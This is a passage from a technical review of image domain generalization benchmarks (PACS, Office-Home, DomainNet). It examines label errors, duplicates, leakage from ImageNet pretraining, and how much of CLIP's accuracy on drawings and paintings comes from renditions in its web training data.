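A record score can also be partly luck, even if every team followed the rules. Suppose 20 methods are equally good, and each PACS average has a random error of 0.5 points, which is typical of the methods in DomainBed. The highest of the 20 scores would then be about 0.9 points too high on average. With 100 methods, it would be about 1.3 points too high.

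The choice of target domains makes this worse. Researchers who work on PACS know that sketches are the hardest test, and can see from earlier papers which ideas raised the sketch score. In the 100-combination search, selecting models with labelled sketches instead of source images raised ERM's accuracy on sketches from 77.8% to 82.7%. Researchers can slowly make a similar selection by publishing the ideas that work on sketches and building on each other's results.

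Nobody seems to have measured how much this has inflated PACS scores. Testing on new sketches of the same seven objects would show whether methods had overfitted to the particular images, but detecting overfitting to sketches as a style would require a new style. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention one partial remedy, a technique from privacy research that limits how much each use of a validation set reveals about it.

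### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Wrong labels do more damage in test data than in training data. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen (2021) point out in *Adaptiope* that networks tolerate a moderate number of wrong training labels if most are correct, but a wrong test label penalises a model for giving the right answer.

Teterwak and colleagues did the widest audit of these datasets. They used their pretrained network to score how well each image matched its class name, with 1 being a perfect match. They then hand-checked a random sample of 100 images from each band of low scores in each dataset. They found too many wrong labels among images scoring below 0.15, so they discarded all of those images.

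This filtering removed 7.64% of DomainNet, or about 45,000 images. It started from the cleaned version of the dataset, so the earlier cleaning had left many doubtful images in place. It appears to have removed about 3% of PACS, because the study's comparison of two models used 9,686 images, 305 fewer than the full dataset. It removed a smaller share of Office-Home than of DomainNet.

These are not error rates, because some discarded images have correct labels and some mislabelled images score above the cut-off. The score also depends on how well the network can classify an image, so a crude but correctly labelled drawing may score low.

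Other evidence is less systematic. *Gradual Source Domain Expansion for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses only 40 classes and four domains of DomainNet because of "a considerable amount of mislabeled data" in the rest. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (Lu and Wang, 2025) notes that people might confuse dog and horse sketches in PACS, but doesn't count such cases.

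Researchers disagree about how clean Office-Home is. *Confusing Pair Correction Based on Category Prototype for Domain Adaptation under Noisy Environments* (2024) calls it "inherently clean" and adds wrong labels artificially. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen report that it has problems similar to those in the older, photo-only Office dataset, though they measured only Office's. They replaced 834 of Office's 2,817 Amazon images, or 30%. Some had the wrong label, such as a laptop labelled as a backpack. Others showed several of the dataset's objects at once, or showed a product in an ordinary room when the domain was meant to have plain backgrounds. Office-Home's Product images also come from Amazon, so similar faults would not be surprising, but we can't infer from this how common they are.

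### Misplaced images and duplicates

An image can have the right class label but the wrong domain label. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted 1,000 images from each DomainNet test set by hand into natural images, renditions such as drawings and paintings, and ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to do the same. At least 5% of the images in the real domain were renditions, and at least 5% in the clipart, painting and infograph domains were natural images. Photographs filed under painting make the painting test easier, and clipart filed under real lets a model train on a style it isn't supposed to have seen.

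The exact share depends on which pictures one counts as natural. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted those with fine, realistic texture, so a very detailed painting could count as misplaced even though it is a painting.

No one seems to have published a count of duplicates in PACS, Office-Home or DomainNet. Rates in other datasets vary widely. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen found 71 duplicates among the Amazon images in Office, about 2.5%. In CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular collections of small photographs, Barz and Denzler found that 3.3% and 10% of the test images, respectively, had duplicates in the training set.

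In a leave-one-domain-out test, duplicate images within one domain can't leak from training to testing, because the whole domain is on one side of the split. They still reduce the number of independent test images and can inflate validation scores on the source domains. Duplicates across domains are more serious because they can appear in both the training and test sets. For example, web searches for "aeroplane painting" and "aeroplane sketch" could return the same picture. PACS also takes both photos and sketches from Sketchy, so some test sketches may be drawings of photos in the training set.

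### Infographics and quick drawings

DomainNet's infograph and quickdraw domains contain faulty examples that are hard to tell apart from difficult ones. An infographic about healthy eating may show apples, carrots and bread, which are all DomainNet classes, but it has only one label, so a model that names one of the other objects is marked wrong. In quickdraw, a hurried player may have drawn only a few lines that nobody could identify.

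No audit seems to give a rate for either fault, and the cleaned version of DomainNet left quickdraw unchanged. The within-domain scores from Peng and colleagues give only a rough indication of these rates, because the network also got some clear images wrong.

### How close scores are to the ceiling

If 3% of a dataset's test labels are wrong, a model that always identifies the object correctly will score 97%. So a score of 97.2% on PACS means that at most 2.8% of the test labels are wrong, averaged over the domains, unless the model has learned to repeat the labeling mistakes.

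Teterwak and colleagues estimated a practical ceiling by fine-tuning their web-pretrained network on 80% of the images from every domain, including the target, and testing it on the rest. The table compares this ceiling with the best score among the domain generalization methods they tested, which started from the same network.

| | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network also trained on the target domain | 97.2% | 86.2% | 70.4% |
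| Best domain generalization method | 97.2% | 88.3% | 63.6% |
| ERM | 85.2% | 75.0% | 50.5% |

The best methods matched this ceiling on PACS and passed it on Office-Home, so it is not a true maximum. Ordinary fine-tuning can destroy useful pretrained features, which some of the other methods are designed to protect. On DomainNet, the best methods still fall almost 7 points short of the ceiling, which is low at 70.4%, partly because of faulty labels and partly because many images are difficult.

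Smaller networks score further below the ceiling on PACS. In the 2025 Mixout experiments, the highest PACS score with ResNet-50 was 87.9%, so the dataset can still separate good methods from bad ones at that size. With the web-pretrained network, the five best methods on PACS already scored between 96.4% and 97.2% in 2024. The 0.8-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is about 80 images, while the label audit discarded roughly 300.

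## How much of the score comes from ImageNet pretraining?

Most of the scores in the previous sections come from networks pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photos. Many of those photos show the same kinds of object as the benchmarks. If such a network recognises dogs in PACS photos after fine-tuning on paintings, cartoons and sketches, it may have learned to do so from ImageNet rather than from the art.

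### The PACS classes in ImageNet

Fine-tuning starts from features the backbone learned to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table compares the seven PACS classes with the class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*.

| PACS class | Match | Nearest ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | close | 118 breeds, from Chihuahua to Mexican hairless |
| Elephant | close | Indian elephant, African elephant, tusker |
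| Guitar | close | acoustic guitar, electric guitar |
| Horse | close but narrow | sorrel (a reddish-brown horse) |
| House | partial | mobile home, palace, barn |
| Person | partial | baseball player, bridegroom, scuba diver |
| Giraffe | missing | none |

If ImageNet's dog breed classes have an average number of images, they contain about 150,000 photos in total, 15 times as many images as all of PACS.

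Classes without a close match in ImageNet can still benefit from pretraining. *One Network Doesn't Rule Them All* (2022) points out that photos of zebras can improve a network's features for horses, because the two animals have similar shapes. Zebras and gazelles may likewise help with giraffes. People also appear in ImageNet photos with other labels, such as "kimono" and "military uniform".

The backbone seems to learn from ImageNet what the benchmark's classes look like in photos, but little about how people draw or paint them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a classifier to pick out about a million natural images from ImageNet, leaving out drawings and other renditions. They separately trained ResNet-50 on these images and on random ImageNet samples of the same size. Accuracy was similar, even on renditions.

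### Overlap with Office-Home and DomainNet

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) matches 164 of DomainNet's 345 classes, or 48%, to ImageNet. These correspond to 463 ImageNet classes because some are broad. "Bird", for example, covers 39 ImageNet species. The researchers first compared class names by computer, then corrected the computer's mistakes by hand, such as a match between "hot dog" and "dog". To check the final list, they tested whether an ImageNet classifier's predictions on DomainNet's photos fell into the right classes.

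*A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2022) says that Office-Home shares many classes with ImageNet, such as chairs, clocks and tables, but no one seems to have published an exact count. For the older, photo-only Office dataset, *One-Shot Adaptation of Supervised Deep Convolutional Models* (2013) counts 16 shared classes out of 31, including backpacks, keyboards and laptops. Office-Home also consists of everyday objects, so its overlap is probably large too.

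### Why photos are a poor test

A backbone pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from far more photos than PACS contains. This weakens the PACS test that holds out photos, which is meant to show whether a network can learn from art and then recognise real objects. *NICO++* (2022) describes ImageNet as an extension of the photo domain in PACS and the real domain in DomainNet. A high score on either domain may only show that fine-tuning did not erase what the network learned in pretraining.

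Li and colleagues noticed this problem when they introduced PACS. They tested uDICA, which Muandet and colleagues proposed in 2013, on fixed features from a pretrained network. Its average of 68.0% was the second highest of the nine methods, but Li and colleagues attributed this mostly to its 91.8% on photos, because the features were already tuned for photo recognition. Without photos, uDICA averages 60.1% and drops to fourth, just behind ordinary fine-tuning. All nine methods did best on photos, by at least 16 points.

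### Changing the backbone

If pretraining matters this much, a better pretrained network should raise the scores without a new domain generalization method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested this by running ERM with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with image augmentation. The last column of the table shows the largest gain over ERM that any of DomainBed's thirteen specialised methods achieved with ResNet-50.

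| Dataset | ERM, ResNet-18 | ERM, ResNet-50 | Gain from larger network (points) | Largest gain from a specialised method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 79.1% | 85.5% | 6.4 | 0.8 (SagNet) |
| Office-Home | 60.0% | 66.5% | 6.5 | 2.2 (CORAL) |
| DomainNet | 35.3% | 40.9% | 5.6 | 0.6 (CORAL) |

The larger network helped about three times as much as the best method on Office-Home, and eight or nine times as much on PACS and DomainNet. Without augmentation, its gain on PACS fell to 3.6 points, but its gains on Office-Home and DomainNet stayed about the same.

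Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that, for networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet is the main influence on domain generalization. Their comparison of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 can't confirm this, because ResNet-50 is deeper as well as more accurate on ImageNet. *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) provides some support. Among the networks it compares on PACS, the best are those with the highest ImageNet accuracy, which aren't always the largest.

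ImageNet accuracy alone can't explain the scores, because the same two networks can rank differently on different datasets. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several ImageNet networks on photos alone and tested them on the other domains. ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, beat DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, on all five of the other DomainNet domains but lost to it on all three of the other Office-Home domains.

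### Testing the pretrained features directly

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that ImageNet pretraining leaks information about the test domain. To show this, they compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a new final layer. Fine-tuning makes more use of the source images, while linear probing relies more on the pretrained features, so fine-tuning should score higher if the source domains provide most of what the network needs.

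They ran both with ERM and ResNet-50. They also measured how far each domain is from ImageNet, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of image features from a pretrained network. A lower FID means the two sets of images are more alike.

| Held-out domain | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | FID from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS photo | 97.7% | 97.4% | 104 |
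| PACS art painting | 71.8% | 86.1% | 128 |
| PACS cartoon | 53.8% | 80.4% | 149 |
| PACS sketch | 45.9% | 77.1% | 210 |
| Office-Home Real-World | 79.7% | 75.7% | 57 |
| Office-Home Art | 64.0% | 61.1% | 62 |
| Office-Home Product | 77.7% | 73.9% | 78 |
| Office-Home Clipart | 50.3% | 51.1% | 92 |

Fine-tuning the whole network on the other three PACS domains brought no benefit on photos but raised accuracy on sketches by 31 points. Across PACS, fine-tuning helped more the further a domain was from ImageNet, as measured by FID. The pattern was nearly as regular on Office-Home. FID is harder to compare between datasets because it also depends on which objects the images show, which may be why PACS photos are further from ImageNet than Office-Home clipart is.

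DomainNet fits the same pattern. In the appendix to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, linear probing was more accurate than fine-tuning on photos (61.9% versus 59.0%) but less accurate on the other five domains. For four domains where linear probing did better, including DomainNet's photos, Yu and colleagues also froze the first one, two or three of ResNet-50's four main blocks and fine-tuned the rest. Accuracy tended to rise as they froze more blocks.

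Linear probing averaged 67.9% on Office-Home, higher than ERM and ten of the thirteen specialised methods in DomainBed, although it does nothing specific to handle new domains. A method could therefore do well on Office-Home just by preserving the pretrained features.

These results show that the pretrained features were already good enough for some of the tests, but they also depend on how well the researchers fine-tuned the network. Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned network scored 65.5% on Office-Home. ERM reached 70.5% with the same type of network in the later Mixout experiments, so careful fine-tuning can beat Yu and colleagues' linear probe.

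### Pretraining without labels

Yu and colleagues recommend comparing methods on networks that start from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without class labels. Their main choice, MoCo-v2, still uses ImageNet's photos. It trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to other images.

With self-supervised weights, fine-tuning beat linear probing on every Office-Home domain for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Changing only the network did not have this effect: with weights pretrained using labels, linear probing still had the higher average for ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16.

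Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that self-supervised weights leak less. Another possible explanation is that self-supervised features are less useful without fine-tuning. SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised method, scored only 7.5% on Office-Home with linear probing but 53.8% after fine-tuning. Linear probing can therefore score far below fine-tuning even when the network has learned a lot from pretraining.

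Replacing the standard weights with MoCo-v2 lowered ERM's accuracy after fine-tuning from 85.3% to 84.1% on PACS, from 65.5% to 57.3% on Office-Home and from 41.5% to 40.4% on DomainNet. Office-Home may depend more on ImageNet's labels because it has many classes and few images of each, whereas PACS has few classes and DomainNet has many more images. Accuracy on PACS photos remained high, at 95.4%, because MoCo-v2 still trains on ImageNet's photos, only without the labels.

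### Training from scratch

Random weights rule out any leak from pretraining, but PACS and Office-Home are too small to train a large network well from scratch. Yu and colleagues could do this only on DomainNet and on NICO++, a dataset of 88,866 photos whose domains are settings such as grass, water and dim light. These are ERM's results on DomainNet with ResNet-50:

| Held-out domain | MoCo-v2 weights | Random weights | Difference (points) |
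|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 54.8% | 42.9% | −11.9 |
| Painting | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.3 |
| Sketch | 46.6% | 40.8% | −5.8 |
| Infograph | 17.5% | 12.5% | −5.0 |
| Clipart | 57.8% | 53.6% | −4.2 |
| Quickdraw | 12.7% | 12.8% | +0.1 |
| Average | 39.3% | 33.3% | −6.0 |

This comparison is probably the most direct estimate of how much pretraining contributes to a DomainNet score. Without pretraining, the network lost about 6 of its 39 points. Its score fell most on photos and didn't fall on quickdraw. But the networks that started from random weights trained for 60,000 steps instead of 15,000, so the loss would probably have been larger with equal training. The comparison also leaves out the effect of ImageNet's labels, which MoCo-v2 doesn't use.

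On NICO++, whose domains are all photos, ERM fell from 71.1% to 49.1%. NICO++ is much smaller than DomainNet, which probably explains part of the larger drop.

### Testing on several domains at once

Yu and colleagues' other concern is oracle selection, which uses labelled target images to choose a model. DomainBed forbids this in the standard comparison, but researchers could still use earlier test results to decide which hyperparameters to search. Researchers also usually choose hyperparameters separately for each held-out domain, so they can tune for one style at a time.

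Yu and colleagues propose testing a single model on several held-out domains. Settings that suit sketches may not suit photos, so there is less to gain from choosing a model by its test results, known as oracle selection. They trained on three DomainNet domains and tested on quickdraw, real and sketch. Oracle selection raised average accuracy by 0.82 points when they could choose a different model for each test domain, and by 0.53 when one model had to serve all three. With the training and test domains swapped, the gains were 0.07 and 0.04 points. On NICO++, requiring a single model reduced the gain by 42% for one group of test domains and 79% for the other.

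The new rankings use pairs of held-out domains for DomainNet but keep the usual leave-one-domain-out test for PACS and Office-Home, because holding out two of their four domains would leave only two for training. Holding out pairs therefore does little for the two smaller datasets.

### How the rankings changed

Yu and colleagues ranked ten methods by their average over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, NICO++ and DomainNet. They compared the old rankings with two new ones, one from ResNet-50 with MoCo-v2 weights and one from ViT-B/16 with MoCo-v3 weights. The table gives the ranks of seven of the methods.

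| Method | Old protocol | MoCo-v2, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CORAL | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fishr | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| SagNet | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| ERM | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| RSC | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| MMD | 10 | 5 | 10 |

SWAD stayed first, and RSC rose from seventh to second. Fishr, which makes gradients vary in similar ways across the source domains, fell below ERM. Yu and colleagues suggest that general approaches such as SWAD's search for flat minima depend less on leaked information.

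Pretraining can't account for all of these changes. MMD's average on DomainNet rose from 23.4% to 39.3% with MoCo-v2, but Yu and colleagues had also changed its hyperparameter range because its training loss would not fall. SagNet's ninth place with MoCo-v2 depends on a reported Office-Home score of 59.2%, but its results for the four domains average 61.2%, which would put it seventh. In the ViT-B/16 ranking, only 0.2 points separate second place from sixth. The new protocol also changed the length of training on DomainNet and the hyperparameter search.

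Yu and colleagues also compared each ranking with the one from training from scratch, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.261 for the old ranking, 0.576 for MoCo-v2 and 0.600 for MoCo-v3. This is some evidence that self-supervised weights give a ranking closer to the one without pretraining. But with only ten methods, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant under the usual two-sided test, and none of the three does.

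The results from scratch also give little support to methods that match features across domains. On DomainNet, SWAD scored 37.5%, ERM 33.3% and CORAL 31.3%, although CORAL had beaten ERM on ResNet-50 with both supervised and MoCo-v2 weights. On NICO++, however, SWAD scored 55.3% from scratch, behind Mixup's 58.8%.

The old protocol is still in use. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares methods on ResNet-50 and takes many of its baseline scores from DomainBed.

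### The case for keeping pretraining

People who build image classifiers rarely start from random weights, because a pretrained network usually gives better results for less work. A test without pretraining therefore measures a system that few people would use. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, which is one reason they recommend self-supervised weights as a compromise. They also say anyone who mainly wants high accuracy on a new domain should use the strongest pretrained weights available.

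Kim and colleagues call the usual ResNet with ImageNet pretraining outdated. They took ConvNeXt-XL, a large network pretrained on an extended ImageNet with 14.1 million images, and fine-tuned it on DomainNet photos alone. It recognised paintings better than existing domain adaptation methods, which started from ordinary ResNets but also used unlabelled paintings. The comparison is deliberately uneven, and it shows how much a practitioner can gain from better pretraining. Adding adaptation methods to stronger networks still helped, but an older method then beat the newest ones.

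Whether to start from pretrained weights depends on what the test is for. Someone choosing a classifier for a new collection of drawings needs to know how accurate the whole system will be, even if part of that accuracy comes from ImageNet. A researcher who says that a method learns what different styles have in common has to show that its gain comes from the source domains. Removing pretraining helps to test the researcher's claim, but it can lead someone choosing a classifier to pick the worse method, since CORAL beat ERM on DomainNet with pretrained weights and lost to it without them.

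A benchmark score is a good guide for practitioners only if pretraining would help as much on their data as it does on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues found that a network pretrained partly on captioned images had the highest accuracy on DomainNet of the networks they tested, but did badly at telling bird species apart in paintings. Yu and colleagues note that in fields such as medicine, cost and privacy make it hard to collect enough varied data to train large models. A backbone that already recognises dogs and guitars has an advantage on PACS that it may not have on medical images.

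## What do these datasets measure in models trained on web-scale images?

A backbone pretrained on ImageNet has learned from many photos of dogs and guitars but very few drawings of them, so sketches are largely new to it. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images have already learned from many paintings, clipart images and sketches, which are common on the web. Without any training on PACS, such a model can beat most of the methods that researchers developed for that dataset.

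### How CLIP learns and classifies

The best known of these models is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced it, together with a dataset of 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists.

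Each training step uses a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs. Let $u_i$ be the list for image $i$ and $v_j$ the list for caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. Their similarity is $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences count. The training loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

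The first term rewards the networks when image $i$ is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second does the same for caption $i$ and the other images.

A trained CLIP model can classify pictures without further training for the task, which is known as zero-shot classification. For PACS, a researcher writes seven captions, one for each class (such as "a photo of a dog"), and runs them through the text encoder. The model predicts the class whose caption is most similar to the picture. Switching to Office-Home only requires a new list of class names.

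### Accuracy on the three datasets

Teterwak and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. OpenCLIP is the web-pretrained network they used for the results in earlier sections. The table compares OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy with its accuracy after fine-tuning on the source domains.

| | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
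|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 97.0% | 85.4% | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuned with ERM | 85.2% | 75.0% | 50.5% |
| Fine-tuned with CLIPood | 96.8% | 88.3% | 63.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy by 9 to 12 points. CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state, gained 3 to 4 points over zero-shot classification on Office-Home and DomainNet but nothing on PACS.

Larger models score higher still. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) reports 98.5% on PACS and 88.8% on Office-Home for CLIP ViT-L/14, with several text prompts, several views of each image and no labelled target images. The model misclassifies about 210 of the 9,991 PACS images, including 183 sketches and one photo. Teterwak and colleagues discarded about 300 PACS images in their label audit, so some of these errors may be due to wrong labels.

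On Office-Home, *SHED* (2026) reports 87.7% for both its own fine-tuned model and an earlier one, CLIPCEIL, compared with 82.4% for zero-shot CLIP. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026), which uses no source images, reports the best results on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet among the zero-shot methods it compares.

Scores are so high that some researchers doubt the datasets are still useful. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that domain generalization benchmarks have too few classes and images to evaluate models like CLIP properly.

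### Styles that are no longer unseen

When sketches are the held-out domain, the leave-one-domain-out test excludes them from fine-tuning but not from pretraining. Domain contamination is the presence of the supposedly unseen domain in a model's pretraining data. It can occur without copies of the test images. If a model is tested on sketches of dogs and its pretraining data contains other sketches of dogs, or even sketches of cats, the sketch style is not new to it.

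LAION-200M is a version of LAION-400M with near-duplicate images removed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that renditions such as drawings, paintings and clipart make up about 8% to 14% of it, compared with 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet. Even 8% of LAION-200M is 16 million images, about 1,600 times the size of PACS.

These numbers show that CLIP could have learned the test styles during training. To measure how much this contributes to its accuracy, researchers have to remove images in those styles from the training data and retrain CLIP.

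### Removing images that resemble the test set

The same group first tried removing only the training images most similar to the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) used test sets based on ImageNet's classes. Two of these test sets contain artistic images: ImageNet-Sketch, and ImageNet-R, which has art, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes. The group found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set.

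CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in its training data, LAION, but only 35% of those whose closest match there was quite different. This difference alone doesn't show that duplicates improve accuracy, because popular objects may be both easier to recognise and more common on the web.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers found the ImageNet training image most similar to each test image, then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. They also added ImageNet's training images to the LAION data. The resulting dataset was still huge, but it was no more similar to the test images than ImageNet is.

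Removing close matches to ImageNet-Sketch eliminated 8.3 million of about 201 million training images and lowered CLIP's accuracy on that dataset from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, removing 5.7 million images lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy as CLIP on ordinary photos, would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so close matches accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead on that dataset.

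The researchers concluded that CLIP had learned more general features from a large and varied dataset. They also pointed out a gap in the test. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, their rule removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals. The later study found at least 11 million renditions in the version of the dataset that these researchers had pruned for all six test sets.

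### Removing whole styles

In that later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried to remove renditions altogether:

1. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, judging mainly by texture, as with the DomainNet images. One researcher did the labeling, and two others relabelled 3,000 of the images as a check. The majority vote agreed with the original label 93% of the time.
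2. They trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these images and chose one for detecting natural images and another for detecting renditions.
3. They made both classifiers strict, so that 98% of the images each one accepted from a validation set were correct. The cost was that both rejected more than half of the images they should have accepted.
4. They ran the classifiers on LAION-200M. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. They left out everything else.
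5. They used the same classifiers to remove misplaced images from the test sets.
6. They trained CLIP models from random weights on LAION-Natural, on mixtures of the two new datasets, and on random samples of LAION-200M.

The table shows the results for training sets of 57 million images. The natural score is an average over five test sets, including DomainNet's real domain. The rendition score is an average over ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and DomainNet's other five domains.

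| Training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. On most of the rendition test sets, the model trained on natural images was about 40% as accurate as the model trained on a random sample. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger datasets. That seems likely, but the original CLIP was trained on about seven times as many images as their largest experiment.

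LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images, but this does not explain the drop, because the two mixtures lack them too and still do well. The researchers did not match the objects shown in LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition, so some of the gain could come from renditions that happen to show more of the test classes. But if LAION-Natural had lacked those objects, its score on natural images should have been lower as well.

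The two studies are compatible. Removing the closest matches to each test sketch has a small effect because CLIP still learns how people draw from the other sketches. Accuracy drops sharply only when nearly all renditions are removed. Even then, CLIP does far better than random guessing, which would score about 0.3% on DomainNet's 345 classes. CLIP therefore learns something useful about drawings from natural images, though much less than its usual scores suggest.

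These experiments did not include PACS or Office-Home. CLIP's scores on those datasets probably also depend on renditions in its training data, since the test styles are much the same. The size of the effect may differ, though, because choosing among PACS's seven classes requires less precise features than choosing among DomainNet's 345.

### Mixing photos and renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition to vary the mixture of styles in the training data. With the total number of images fixed, a balanced mixture gave the best overall accuracy on natural images and renditions. The exact range is unclear because the paper's text gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1, while a figure caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1.

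Another experiment kept the natural images fixed and added increasing numbers of renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Still, a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of extra natural images. Someone building a classifier for drawings would therefore do better to collect some drawings than more photos.

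### Splitting the test images by how well pretraining covered them

Teterwak and colleagues asked a related question, whether models fine-tuned with domain generalization methods learn anything from the source domains that CLIP did not already provide. They divided the test images rather than changing the pretraining data.

They reused the matching score from their label audit, which they call the alignment score and calculate before fine-tuning:

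$$\text{alignment} = \frac{f_I(\text{image}) \cdot f_T(\text{caption})}{\lVert f_I(\text{image})\rVert\,\lVert f_T(\text{caption})\rVert}$$

Here $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and the caption has the form "A photo of a dog". In the audit, they discarded images scoring below 0.15. They also left out the few above 0.4, because these often contained the class name as written text. They divided the rest at 0.21, roughly where the accuracy of existing methods began to rise. They acknowledge that this choice was somewhat subjective.

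The table gives accuracy on the two parts of each dataset. "Well aligned" means a score above the dividing line. MPA averages the network's weights during training. The last row gives the accuracy of the network that was also trained on part of the target domain.

| | PACS, well aligned | PACS, poorly aligned | Office-Home, well aligned | Office-Home, poorly aligned | DomainNet, well aligned | DomainNet, poorly aligned |
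|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 98.5% | 81.4% | 88.9% | 48.1% | 74.9% | 26.3% |
| ERM | 87.1% | 76.9% | 78.1% | 42.9% | 63.1% | 22.3% |
| MIRO with MPA | 98.1% | 87.8% | 90.7% | 60.0% | 78.2% | 33.1% |
| CLIPood | 97.7% | 87.2% | 90.9% | 63.9% | 78.9% | 33.9% |
| Also trained on target | 97.8% | 92.9% | 88.5% | 61.9% | 81.6% | 48.8% |

Every method did much worse on the poorly aligned images. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on what CLIP learned in pretraining and add little from the source domains. Newer methods were not necessarily better on these images. CLIPood averaged 57.1% over five datasets, and the older combination of MIRO and MPA averaged 57.2%.

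On PACS, fine-tuning CLIP with CLIPood reduced errors on poorly aligned images but increased them on well-aligned images, which CLIP already handled well. Among 8,621 well-aligned images, it corrected 70 of the zero-shot model's mistakes but introduced 179 new ones. Among 1,065 poorly aligned images, it corrected 62 and introduced 15.

These results show that the methods learn something useful from the source domains. On the poorly aligned part of Office-Home, CLIPood scored almost 16 points higher than zero-shot CLIP and even beat the network trained on the target domain.

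The alignment score is also partly circular as an explanation. Researchers compute it by comparing an image with its label, using the same model they then fine-tune, so a low score means little more than that the image is hard for zero-shot CLIP to classify. An image can be hard for many reasons besides an unfamiliar style. Scores tended to be lower when the object was small, and the poorly aligned part of PACS consists largely of people. In a hand check of images scoring between 0.15 and 0.20, 11% of the labels in DomainNet and 12% in Office-Home were wrong.

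In the last row of the table, a network that has also trained on the target style still gets about half of the images wrong on the poorly aligned part of DomainNet. A better domain generalization method might close the 15-point gap between CLIPood and that network, but most of the remaining errors probably have little to do with the held-out style.

Teterwak and colleagues also divided the images by their similarity to the nearest picture in LAION-400M, where they found exact copies of some test images. This division separated easy from difficult images much less well than alignment did. On DomainNet, the two parts differed by 6 points, compared with 45 points for MIRO with MPA when divided by alignment. A similar picture in the pretraining data seems to help little unless CLIP has also learned to connect that kind of picture with the right word.

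### Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet

If CLIP's pretraining covers the usual benchmarks, researchers can look for less familiar data. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, counting each style in PACS and Office-Home as a separate dataset. They scored each dataset by how unfamiliar it is compared with ImageNet.

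The score is the average of two parts. The first estimates how much the dataset's images differ from ImageNet's photos, using a network designed to recognise when an input is far from its training data. The second is the probability CLIP assigns to the dataset's own class names when ImageNet's class names are also options. A high probability means that ImageNet has no good substitute for those classes.

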